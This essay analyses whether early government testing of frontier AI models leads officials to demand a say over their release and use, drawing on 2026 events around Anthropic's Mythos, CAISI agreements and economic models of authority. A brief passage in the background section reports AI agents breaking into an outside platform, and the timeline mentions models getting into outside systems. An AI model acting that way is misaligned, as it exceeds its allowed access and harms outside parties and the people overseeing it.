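# Whether early government access to AGI would lead officials to demand a role in decisions about its use

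## Background: early access, and who decides how a frontier model is used

Since 2024, government testers in the United States and Britain have examined some of the most capable AI systems before their public release. The American testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The testers look for dangers, such as help with hacking or with biological weapons, and report what they find to the company, which decides what to do about it.

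That arrangement is modest, but it might not stay modest if the system being tested were an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the intellectual work of skilled people. Officials who had seen such a system might be content to know about it, or they might want a say in when the company releases it, how the armed forces use it, and how the company uses it internally.

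A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability at the time, so older models lose the label as better ones appear. Its developer is the company that builds it and, by default, decides who may use it and how.

### What counts as AGI

AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as skilled people, though some definitions set a higher or lower bar. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to *AGI*, a survey of definitions by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, he meant systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations", so military use was part of the idea from the start. OpenAI's 2018 charter used an economic test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform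 humans at most economically valuable work". METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower bar, requiring only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Both models are several generations old. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, also divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes comparing a system on each one with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system that beat the median adult on all ten would be very different from one that reached the 99th percentile on all ten. Burnell and colleagues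 think even the stronger result would call for further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability. They also find existing tests too limited to make this comparison reliably, especially for learning, attention and social understanding.

Testers will have a new model's scores on hacking, biology and so on, but whether to call it AGI will be a judgment, quite possibly a disputed one. Officials could demand a role in decisions about a model's use well before anyone agrees that it is AGI, or they could fail to notice that it is.

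A recent change in the US government's terminology has made this harder to follow. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. A federal document about super intelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI software.

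### Testing access and operational access

Early access is any access a government gets to a model before its general release. It takes two forms, which are easily confused. Testing access lets a government measure what the model can do and how dangerous it is, for example whether it can find vulnerabilities in a bank's software. Operational access lets a government use the model for its own work, such as cyber defence or intelligence, where it would want the list of vulnerabilities.

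The distinction is less clear in practice, because several of the agencies that help test models would also have obvious uses for a very capable one. They join in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (which gathers electronic intelligence), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of some models before release, gives agencies time to probe them for "offensive and defensive cyber applications", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.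 Officials who learn what a model could do to a foreign network also learn how they could use it.

### The developer decides by default

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. The developer chooses the release date, customers and safeguards, and decides how to use the model internally. It is still subject to ordinary contract and criminal law, and people who suffer harm can sue. AI has no counterpart to the federal agency that runs crash tests on cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards, a contrast the Associated Press drew in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

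Much of ordinary law applies only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a lawsuit may change how a developer behaves next time, but it gives officials no role in the developer's decisions.

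The White House has so far left the default in place, at least in its formal policy. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would check that they were doing it, according to the Associated Press.

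The decisions that the developer makes by default are of three kinds, and officials may care about one of them and ignore the others.

A release decision determines when a model is released, who can use it and what safeguards it has. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in cyber defences. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use it, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

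A government-use decision determines what a government may do with a model it has obtained. For example, the armed forces might want to use Claude, Anthropic's main line of models, for a task that Anthropic's terms prohibit. One side would then have to concede, or they would stop working together. The Defense Department and Anthropic did have a dispute over contract terms, and by May 2026 they were fighting two lawsuits over whether the department could lawfully declare the company a supply-chain risk.

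An internal-use decision determines how a developer uses a model inside the company. For example, a developer might have an unreleased model write the code for its successor. A rule about releases would not cover this use, because no customer has access to the model. METR counts the automation of AI research by systems short of AGI among the things that could bring AGI sooner. Most of the power from AGI itself might come from internal use, since a company could run the system on its own projects for months without selling it to anyone.

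### A scale of roles

A role is any part that officials have in one of these decisions. Roles run from very slight to total:

| Role | What officials can do |
|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what a model can do, or that a release is coming |
| Being consulted | Give an opinion before the developer decides, which the developer may ignore |
| Delaying or blocking | Hold up a decision for a time, or stop it |
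| Choosing who gets access | Pick the companies, agencies or countries that may use the model |
| Setting terms of use | Lay down what users may do with it and which safeguards stay on |
| Directing use | Tell the developer what to put the model to work on |
| Owning | Hold the system, or the company that built it |

The scale is ordered roughly by how much discretion the developer loses, but a government can take a later step without having taken the earlier ones. A defence ministry can negotiate terms of use in a contract without having any power to delay a release, and a government that blocks a release may know nothing about what the same model is doing inside the company. "Soft nationalization" means growing state control over AI companies without a transfer of ownership. On this scale, it is a gradual move towards "directing use" that stops before "owning".

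A demand is a bid by officials for a larger role than they have. It can be a statute or a phone call. A developer may comply with a demand whether it has strong legal powers behind it or none. Developers may also offer officials a role that nobody demanded, so it is hard to infer a demand from the role alone.

### What American testers receive

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute was to receive major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and give feedback on possible safety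 improvements. NIST declined to share the memorandums, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", Nextgov/FCW reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore know the terms only from press releases and the companies' own accounts, which may omit some clauses.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He directed it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

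Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can find out, for example, whether a model could help someone with a pathogen, a request the finished model is supposed to refuse. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use material that they couldn't show to a company's ordinary staff.

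OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements to fit the new directives. According to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said only that the partnerships were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs". NIST talked mainly about safety research in 2024, but in 2026 it talked about national security and about giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. By then, classified evaluations had also been added to the unclassified ones in Lutnick's directives. The change brings the testing closer to the parts of government that would have the most use for a powerful model, though it is possible to read too much into press releases.

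Two company accounts from September 2025 show more clearly what testers work with from day to day. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said it gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers also got prototypes of safeguards that were not yet live, internal documents on known weaknesses, and the scores from the filters that detect forbidden requests. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily at critical moments.

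OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes narrower access for the American body, CAISI, than for the British one. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version to test its security. It found two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. UK AISI received deeper access, including to the written reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors.

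Testing gives the government some influence, because a developer that hears about a serious flaw from government experts will usually want to fix it. But NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements", which seems accurate, since the testers' role on the scale falls between being informed and being consulted.

### What they do not receive

None of the public descriptions mentions a right to delay or veto a release. The testers can give a model questions and tasks, but they don't have the kinds of control that would matter if it were an AGI. They can't assign it to government work, tell the developer to stop using it, or decide who else may have it.

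The descriptions also don't mention a general view of internal use. Testing a model on an evaluator's tasks doesn't show what tasks the developer gives it or how many copies are running. OpenAI has promised much more access to four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, under agreements signed in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, according to ITPro. METR's work includes OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success. CAISI may have similar access that hasn't been announced, but on the public record a few private evaluators have a closer view of OpenAI's internal use than the government does. Like the government, they depend on the company for access, since the big developers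 can limit what such evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted.

CAISI would also struggle to use much more access than it gets. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. It had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

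An engineer at the Commerce Department who has spent a week with an unreleased model is rarely the official who would call a chief executive and ask for a delay, so someone has to pass the finding on to more senior officials. A direct line to the White House means fewer people have to relay it. Now that the public reports have ended, outsiders can no longer easily tell what was passed on.

### Does access cause the demand?

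Whether early access would lead officials to demand a role depends on whether they would make such demands after getting access and whether they would have made the same demands without it.

In the Mythos episode, officials demanded a role after the government had early access, but the access may not have been the reason. American testers had been seeing Anthropic's models since 2024, and in 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan for wider access to Mythos. But Anthropic had also publicly announced what Mythos could do, and Claims Journal dates the administration's faster pace on AI policy from that announcement. The White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director all took a larger part in the matter. The announcement alone gave grounds for alarm, and what the testers passed on may have added a great deal to that alarm or nothing at all.

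NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while officials were worried about Mythos, so their worry may have led to early access as much as it resulted from it. Alternatively, the model's abilities may have caused both. Cases where officials had early access and asked for nothing more, or where they demanded a say over a system they had never seen, could separate these explanations.

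## Why seeing what a system can do may make officials want a say

A finding about an AI model starts to matter politically when it reaches an official who would gain from changing what the developer does next. The official might fear being blamed for a danger, want the capability for government work, or worry about a rival getting it. Most findings never lead to demands. For example, a tester might tell the company that a model writes convincing phishing emails, and nobody in the White House would hear about it.

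### Blame, use and rivalry

Officials can call it bad luck if hackers shut down a hospital with a tool nobody in government had heard of, but if they had been briefed on the tool a month earlier, their opponents will ask what they did about it. The New York Times' *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026) cites people in the industry and the administration who said the White House wanted to avoid political repercussions from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack.

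A White House briefing helped alarm Vice President JD Vance in April 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026). Vance then told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to protect. Officials later asked Anthropic to delay widening access. This is about the most direct link in the public record between officials learning what a system can do and demanding a say in its use, but they may not have learned it from government testers. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) traces the administration's interest in a clampdown to warnings from companies that had received early access to Mythos.

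Officials fear being blamed for different things. In May 2026, those responsible for economic growth worried about complicating the deployment of new models, while the national security community worried about a major AI-enabled attack, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The same test result could therefore lead to a demand for delay or to no demand, depending on which officials received it.

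A dangerous capability can also be useful to the government. The Times reported that the administration was considering whether new models could give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies cyber capabilities. National Security Agency staff who tested Mythos were impressed by how quickly it searched for security flaws, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. By 17 April, within weeks of the model's announcement, the administration was seeking wider access to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

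An agency that wants a model can usually buy it, so it has no need for a say over other customers unless supply is short. When Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the Mythos programme, for a total of roughly 120, officials objected over both security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They worried that Anthropic couldn't serve the newcomers and the government at once. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". If Anthropic was right, officials had either misjudged the supply or cared mainly about security.

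Rivalry between countries makes officials want to keep a powerful model away from competitors without slowing down the company that built it. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump said the administration was "looking at controls" and, in the same answer, warned against restrictions that would put the United States second to China. Rivalry therefore seems more likely to lead to demands about foreign users than to delays at home.

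Some of what officials asked for in 2026 fits that expectation. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). But Britain is an ally, so the September request seems to have been motivated more by fear of an attack than by fear of a competitor.

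### Herd's argument: security officials notice first

Seth Herd, who writes about keeping AGI under human control, argued in 2024 that people in national security are the most likely to act on such knowledge. Herd's short post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, appeared soon after the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a government-led AGI project. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.) Herd expected politicians to miss the implications of AGI until very late, reasoning that people are foolish outside their own expertise, but thought it out of the question that the whole national security community would miss them too.

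Herd agreed with sceptics that nationalization and a new Manhattan Project were both unlikely, but thought the government could gain a say without either. A few armed officials could visit the company and tell it that the government "wants in on all consequential decisions". The government would then help decide how to keep the system under control, and later how to use it for economic and military purposes. Herd expected Congress to quickly change any law that stood in the way.

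Involvement could start much more gently than that. Herd has also imagined visitors who say that their bosses would just like to follow the company's progress, and that everyone would prefer to keep Congress out of it. A reader suggested that government involvement might just mean companies appointing people like Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to their boards. Herd accepted this as the low end of the range, but added that OpenAI might instead have appointed Nakasone to prevent worries about its security.

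Another reader objected that politicians depend on technology companies for favourable coverage, and that nobody could secretly prepare a takeover of firms that carry everyone's messages. Herd replied that this might protect Google and Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't control media. Herd, who admitted to not being a legal expert, also thought existing security laws would be enough.

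Events in 2026 support only part of the argument. The National Security Agency was an early and enthusiastic user of Mythos, and CAISI's informal channel to the White House is the sort of quiet arrangement Herd had in mind. But Vance, a politician, became alarmed within weeks of the model's announcement. Politicians may not see the significance of what they read in the newspaper but still react quickly to a briefing, which would make access more important than Herd supposed.

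Informal involvement also makes the question harder to study, because a visit or a phone call leaves little public record. A lack of published demands is therefore weak evidence that officials made none.

### Why informed superiors interfere more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how knowledge turns formal authority, the right to decide, into real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors, for example, may have the right to reject a manager's plans but approve every one because only the manager understands the business.

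In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. The superior gets B from their own favourite project and αB from the subordinate's favourite, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The subordinate then makes a recommendation, and the superior decides.

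An uninformed superior accepts the recommendation. Some of the projects are very bad, so choosing blindly is dangerous, while the subordinate's favourite is at least worth something. An informed superior simply picks the best project and ignores the recommendation if it differs. The superior's expected payoff is therefore:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of learning

The first term covers the cases in which the superior knows enough to choose. The second covers those in which only the subordinate knows, so the subordinate gets its way. If learning becomes easier, the superior learns more often and E rises. Real authority moves to the superior, although nobody's formal rights have changed. Early access to a frontier model could shift real authority to a government in the same way, since it makes learning about the model much easier.

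The developer decides by default, so the American government is not its superior. A variant that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation fits better. The subordinate can start a project without prior approval, and the superior can stop it afterwards, but stopping it has serious drawbacks. The superior therefore tolerates small disagreements and overrules the subordinate when a lot is at stake. The White House had no specific legal authority to restrict Mythos, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request, as Transformer pointed out. But ignoring it would have worsened an already poor relationship, so officials had some leverage, though using it had drawbacks.

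### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and the application to AI is not Aghion and Tirole's. Suppose a developer has built a very capable model and plans to release it to everyone next week. The government's best option, worth 100 to it, is for hospitals and power companies to have exclusive access for a month before the public release. The developer's plan is worth 60 to the government. Forcing the developer to change its plan would subtract 10, because of legal trouble and lost goodwill.

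| | Developer's plan stands | Government intervenes | What an informed government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large disagreement | 60 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Intervenes |
| Small disagreement | 95 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Leaves the plan alone |

With the large disagreement, a government gains 30 by intervening if it knows which option is best for it. Without that knowledge, it accepts the 60, because intervening might do more harm than good. With the small disagreement, even a fully informed government does nothing, because it would give up 10 to gain 5.

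Officials make a demand if they know of a better option than the developer's choice, if the difference is large enough, and if enforcing the change isn't too difficult. Early access mainly affects the first condition, and doesn't fully satisfy it. A test can show that a model breaks into bank software without showing whether a month's delay is better than a week's. Access may also reveal that officials and the developer agree, which makes a demand less likely. It has little effect on how difficult enforcement is, which depends mostly on the government's legal powers.

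If the system is an AGI and the stakes are ten times higher, then in the case of small disagreement the government's best option is worth 1,000 and the developer's plan 950. The proportional difference is the same as before, but the gap is now 50, so intervening is worthwhile unless the value lost by intervening has grown at least fivefold. Officials might therefore leave a developer alone for years and then start to intervene, even though they trust it no less than before.

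The model has an exception for cases where the subordinate might favour a project that would harm the superior. An uninformed superior can then withhold approval, instead of accepting the recommendation, until the subordinate provides information that rules out the harm. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, proposed something like this when he compared oversight of AI to the approval of new drugs, which companies must prove safe before selling. Officials who are ignorant and frightened may therefore demand a larger role than officials who have looked at the system and know what worries them.

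### Expected interference and the developer's effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who interferes a lot gets less work out of the subordinate. The subordinate investigates projects in the hope of carrying out its favourite, which is worth b to it. If the superior will overrule it half the time, that effort is worth only about half as much. The subordinate raises its effort until the marginal cost equals (1 − E) × b, where E is the probability that the superior interferes, so effort falls as E rises.

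To continue the example, suppose that the developer's probability of finding a good plan is 1 − E, which follows if the cost of effort rises with its square at a suitable rate, and that the costs of testing and intervening are left out. A government that never learns its best option gets 60. One that learns it a fifth of the time gets 0.2 × 100 plus 0.8 × 0.8 × 60, or about 58, because the occasional good decision doesn't make up for the developer's lost effort. The government does better than it would in total ignorance only if it knows its best option more than a third of the time.

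This depends on how strongly the developer reacts. If its effort didn't fall at all, the government that knows its best option a fifth of the time would get 68. Investors and competitors push AI companies to work hard whatever Washington does, so their effort might fall only slightly. It might also fall for only some kinds of work. For example, a company that expects officials to rewrite its release plans might put less thought into the plans but just as much into the model.

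A superior can limit the damage by getting a reputation for intervening only in important matters. That takes restraint, since an informed superior is always tempted to correct small things too. It also takes some unity among superiors. The Journal reported that frustrated administration officials wanted more say over how the national cyber director was handling Mythos. Superiors who disagree with one another may each learn more, and any one of them may block a decision, but a clever subordinate may also play them off against each other.

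The subordinate also chooses how much to tell the superior. In the model, it gains from sharing information only if the superior's preferred project would give it a large enough share of the benefit it would get from its own. A developer with a finished AI system and a settled plan therefore has almost no reason to share what it knows unless it expects the government to agree with its plan. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that executives who found dangerous biological capabilities in a system might hesitate to tell an administration that reacts unpredictably. Yet developers do give early access, so they must have motives that the model leaves out. One is the hope of avoiding "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

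### The obsolescing bargain

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior learns more but has the same power throughout. The economist Raymond Vernon described relationships in which power also shifts, an idea from his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* called the obsolescing bargain. According to Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the obsolescing bargain to the political bargaining model* (2009), it was long the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and the countries where they invest.

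Suppose a foreign company is deciding whether to dig a copper mine. Nobody knows how much copper there is, and the company can take its money elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes and few conditions. Ten years later, everyone knows the mine is profitable. The company can't move it, and the government no longer has to persuade the company to come, so the government asks for higher taxes or a share of the mine.

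A developer's position could change in a similar way. While AGI is a speculative project, a government has reason to offer easy terms and let investors take the risk. Once the system works and the data centres are built, the government has less reason to do so. Early access would let officials learn sooner that the system was valuable, but they could learn much the same from the company's sales. The bargain is about money as much as safety, and officials can want a share in an AI company without having tested its model. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies.

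The comparison is limited because a model is easier to move than a mine. A company can copy the model's files to another country in hours, and its researchers can follow. But much of the company's investment is in buildings and chips, which are harder to move, and it may need the government's permission to move even the files.

As Sauvant and Wells (2021) point out in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, international investment agreements now make it harder than it once was for governments to renegotiate bargains with foreign investors. These agreements would be of little help to an American developer in a dispute with Washington, because they protect only foreign investors.

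Companies that foresee the change in terms may invest less. Fioretti, Iaria and colleagues (2022), in *Sovereign Hold-Up and Technology Adoption*, studied this problem in the North Sea and noted that causal evidence on it is scarce. The prediction resembles Aghion and Tirole's loss of initiative, except that the company worries about what the government will take rather than what it knows.

### Officials may not grasp or believe what they see

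If early access causes officials to demand a say, their demands should come soon after briefings and concern what the briefings revealed, but there are good reasons to expect a different pattern.

Officials might see an AGI and not be impressed. Test results are technical and uncertain, and they reach senior officials through several layers of busy people. Companies have said openly for years that they were building AGI, and governments mostly treated them like other exciting technology firms. Developers also profit from making their products sound formidable. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* remarked that the unveiling of Mythos felt like a marketing campaign. An official who has heard many such announcements could reasonably discount the next one, even if it is true.

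Officials sceptical of AI's dangers have changed their minds before. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounted that Vance, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios had all dismissed fears about AI, and that about a year later their administration was considering government review of new models. In spring 2026 Sacks was still saying that people were treating Mythos as an existential threat and that it wasn't one, provided everyone used the tools to strengthen their defences, but he eventually conceded that its cyber risks were "more on the real side".

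Hacking is unusually easy to demonstrate, though. A model finds a hole in a program, an expert confirms it, and the official can understand the problem without a theory of intelligence. An AGI's most important abilities might be planning a year of research or running a large organisation, which nobody can demonstrate in an afternoon. If this view is right, briefings on such abilities will change little, and officials will demand a role after accidents or very visible feats. They would then watch hacking closely and neglect a system's general ability, even if that mattered more.

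### Access may satisfy them

On another view, officials lack time to prepare, and early access gives it to them. They can repair their own systems, warn the power companies and write a plan, which makes the release less frightening. In the worked example, this preparation might raise the value of the developer's plan from 60 to 95. The officials would know more and have less reason to intervene. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves this effect out, because in that model learning reveals what the projects are worth but doesn't change it.

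In May 2026, according to the Times, some officials were pushing for a system that would give the government first access to new models without blocking their release. Outside government, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* for voluntary testing before release, partly because the administration had no authority to require it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged that, in the case of Mythos, a few weeks' lead time might have been all that defenders needed.

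But officials asked for limits on access as well as time. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. According to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, a White House official told CNBC in July that testing was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. The article also reported another source's statement to CNBC that the White House would decide which organisations could test or use the most advanced models. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the official was describing the formal rules and the source was describing the practice.

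If access satisfies officials, their demands should shrink as testing becomes routine, and they should ask only for earlier or deeper testing. Access seems most likely to satisfy them when they can deal with the danger quickly. Defences against biological weapons take much longer to build than software patches, so officials given a month's notice of a dangerous model might strongly want to stop it and have no other remedy. Preparation also doesn't help much if officials want to use the system themselves or keep it from a rival.

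### The demand may come without access

Someone sceptical that access matters could agree that officials will want control of AGI but deny that testing has much to do with it. Governments pay attention to anything that might change the balance of power. They can read a company's announcements, watch its revenue and spy on its foreign competitors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is unlikely to dominate the world, because its government starts with far more hard power and can step in once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful. Trump's interest in owning part of the industry and Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos both fit this view, since neither involves government testers.

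Securitisation, a political process described by the British security think tank RUSI, could have the same result. It means recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller group of decision-makers. RUSI sees this happening in American policy on frontier models, including in the government's claim that it should see them before anyone else. Early access would then be one of officials' first demands, and it would precede their other demands without having caused them.

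On this view, governments that have never tested a model would ask for as large a role in decisions about its use as governments that have. Their demands would follow public milestones and foreign advances, regardless of when private briefings took place. If one developer gave early access and an equally capable competitor refused, officials would press both about equally hard, or press the competitor harder.

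This is the most serious of the three objections, because the motives it relies on are old and don't depend on officials understanding AI. But it explains why officials want power better than it explains what they do with it. In one step of Forethought's argument, the government monitors the company, which requires information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an official may badly want the final say and still not know what to choose. So access could affect what officials demand and when, even if they already wanted control. Officials who had only read about a system might call for a halt to its release or a share of the company, while those who had tested it might ask for three more weeks so that the water companies could finish their repairs.

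## What the US government asked for when new models were released in 2026

At the start of April 2026, American officials had no established role in deciding who could use a frontier model. Within three months they had forced two models off the market and were reviewing the customers of a third. In July the White House said all such decisions belonged to the companies.

| Date | What officials had seen | What they asked for | Role they gained |
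|---|---|---|---|
| April | Briefings on Mythos before its announcement | No extension to about 70 more organisations | Delaying, then approving a list of partners |
| 2 June | Mythos in limited use | Up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Being consulted, and a share in choosing early users |
| 12 June | Tests of Fable 5 before release, then a warning from Amazon | Government approval before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Blocking |
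| Late June | About a month of previews of GPT-5.6 | A preview limited to about 20 companies | Delaying, and choosing who got access |
| July and August | No single model | A say over early users, by some accounts | Disputed |
| 29 September | Companies' reports of models getting into outside systems | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Very little |

### April: officials object to a wider circle for Mythos

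An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company had briefed senior people across the US government on everything Mythos could do, in both attack and defence, before any outsider received the model (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). Anthropic also held discussions with CAISI and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks.

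Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction on Mythos. On 7 April, the company announced the model but withheld it from the public, giving it instead to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Glasswing began with 12 partners, and Anthropic soon added about 40 more in consultation with security agencies, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). No report describes officials objecting at this stage. By 16 April, they were negotiating to use the model themselves, despite the Pentagon's efforts to blacklist the company, according to Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

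At the end of April, members of the administration told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported the objection first, and an administration official, who asked for anonymity, confirmed it to Bloomberg on 29 April (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The evidence that officials were worried about computing capacity is weaker, since it comes only from the Journal's unnamed sources. Officials also had a security reason to hesitate, because Bloomberg had found that a few unauthorised users in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

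Anthropic didn't deny the objection. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved it. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, the company announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). So officials failed to keep the group of partners small, but they had begun to approve its members. It is unclear whether they demanded the list or Anthropic volunteered it.

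The new arrangement soon led to a dispute over some 50 organisations that were not on the approved list. The Washington Post broke the story, but later accounts differ. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic told officials it had expanded the list. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says the 50 already had access when Anthropic disclosed them. Herrera and Nolan's account would suggest that Anthropic bypassed an approval, while Gizmodo's would suggest more that officials had not been fully informed. One of the organisations was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

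Officials had a full briefing on Mythos and apparently accepted its release to about 50 partners. Their knowledge of the model gave them a reason to care who had it, but they objected only when Anthropic planned to more than double the number of partners.

### The May draft and Executive Order 14409

By early May the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives to design a process for reviewing new models. Companies received a draft later that month. The full text, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let developers give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days.

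Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, CyberScoop reported. He disliked "certain aspects" of the draft and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks had gone to Trump the night before with the industry's concerns, including a fear that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

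Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes it as a scaled-down form of federal oversight and points to two features, the shorter period of access and the ban on licensing. Only the shorter period was new, a cut from 90 days to 30 won by industry opponents of the May draft. The licensing clause had appeared word for word in that draft, and the rest of the section on frontier models barely changed.

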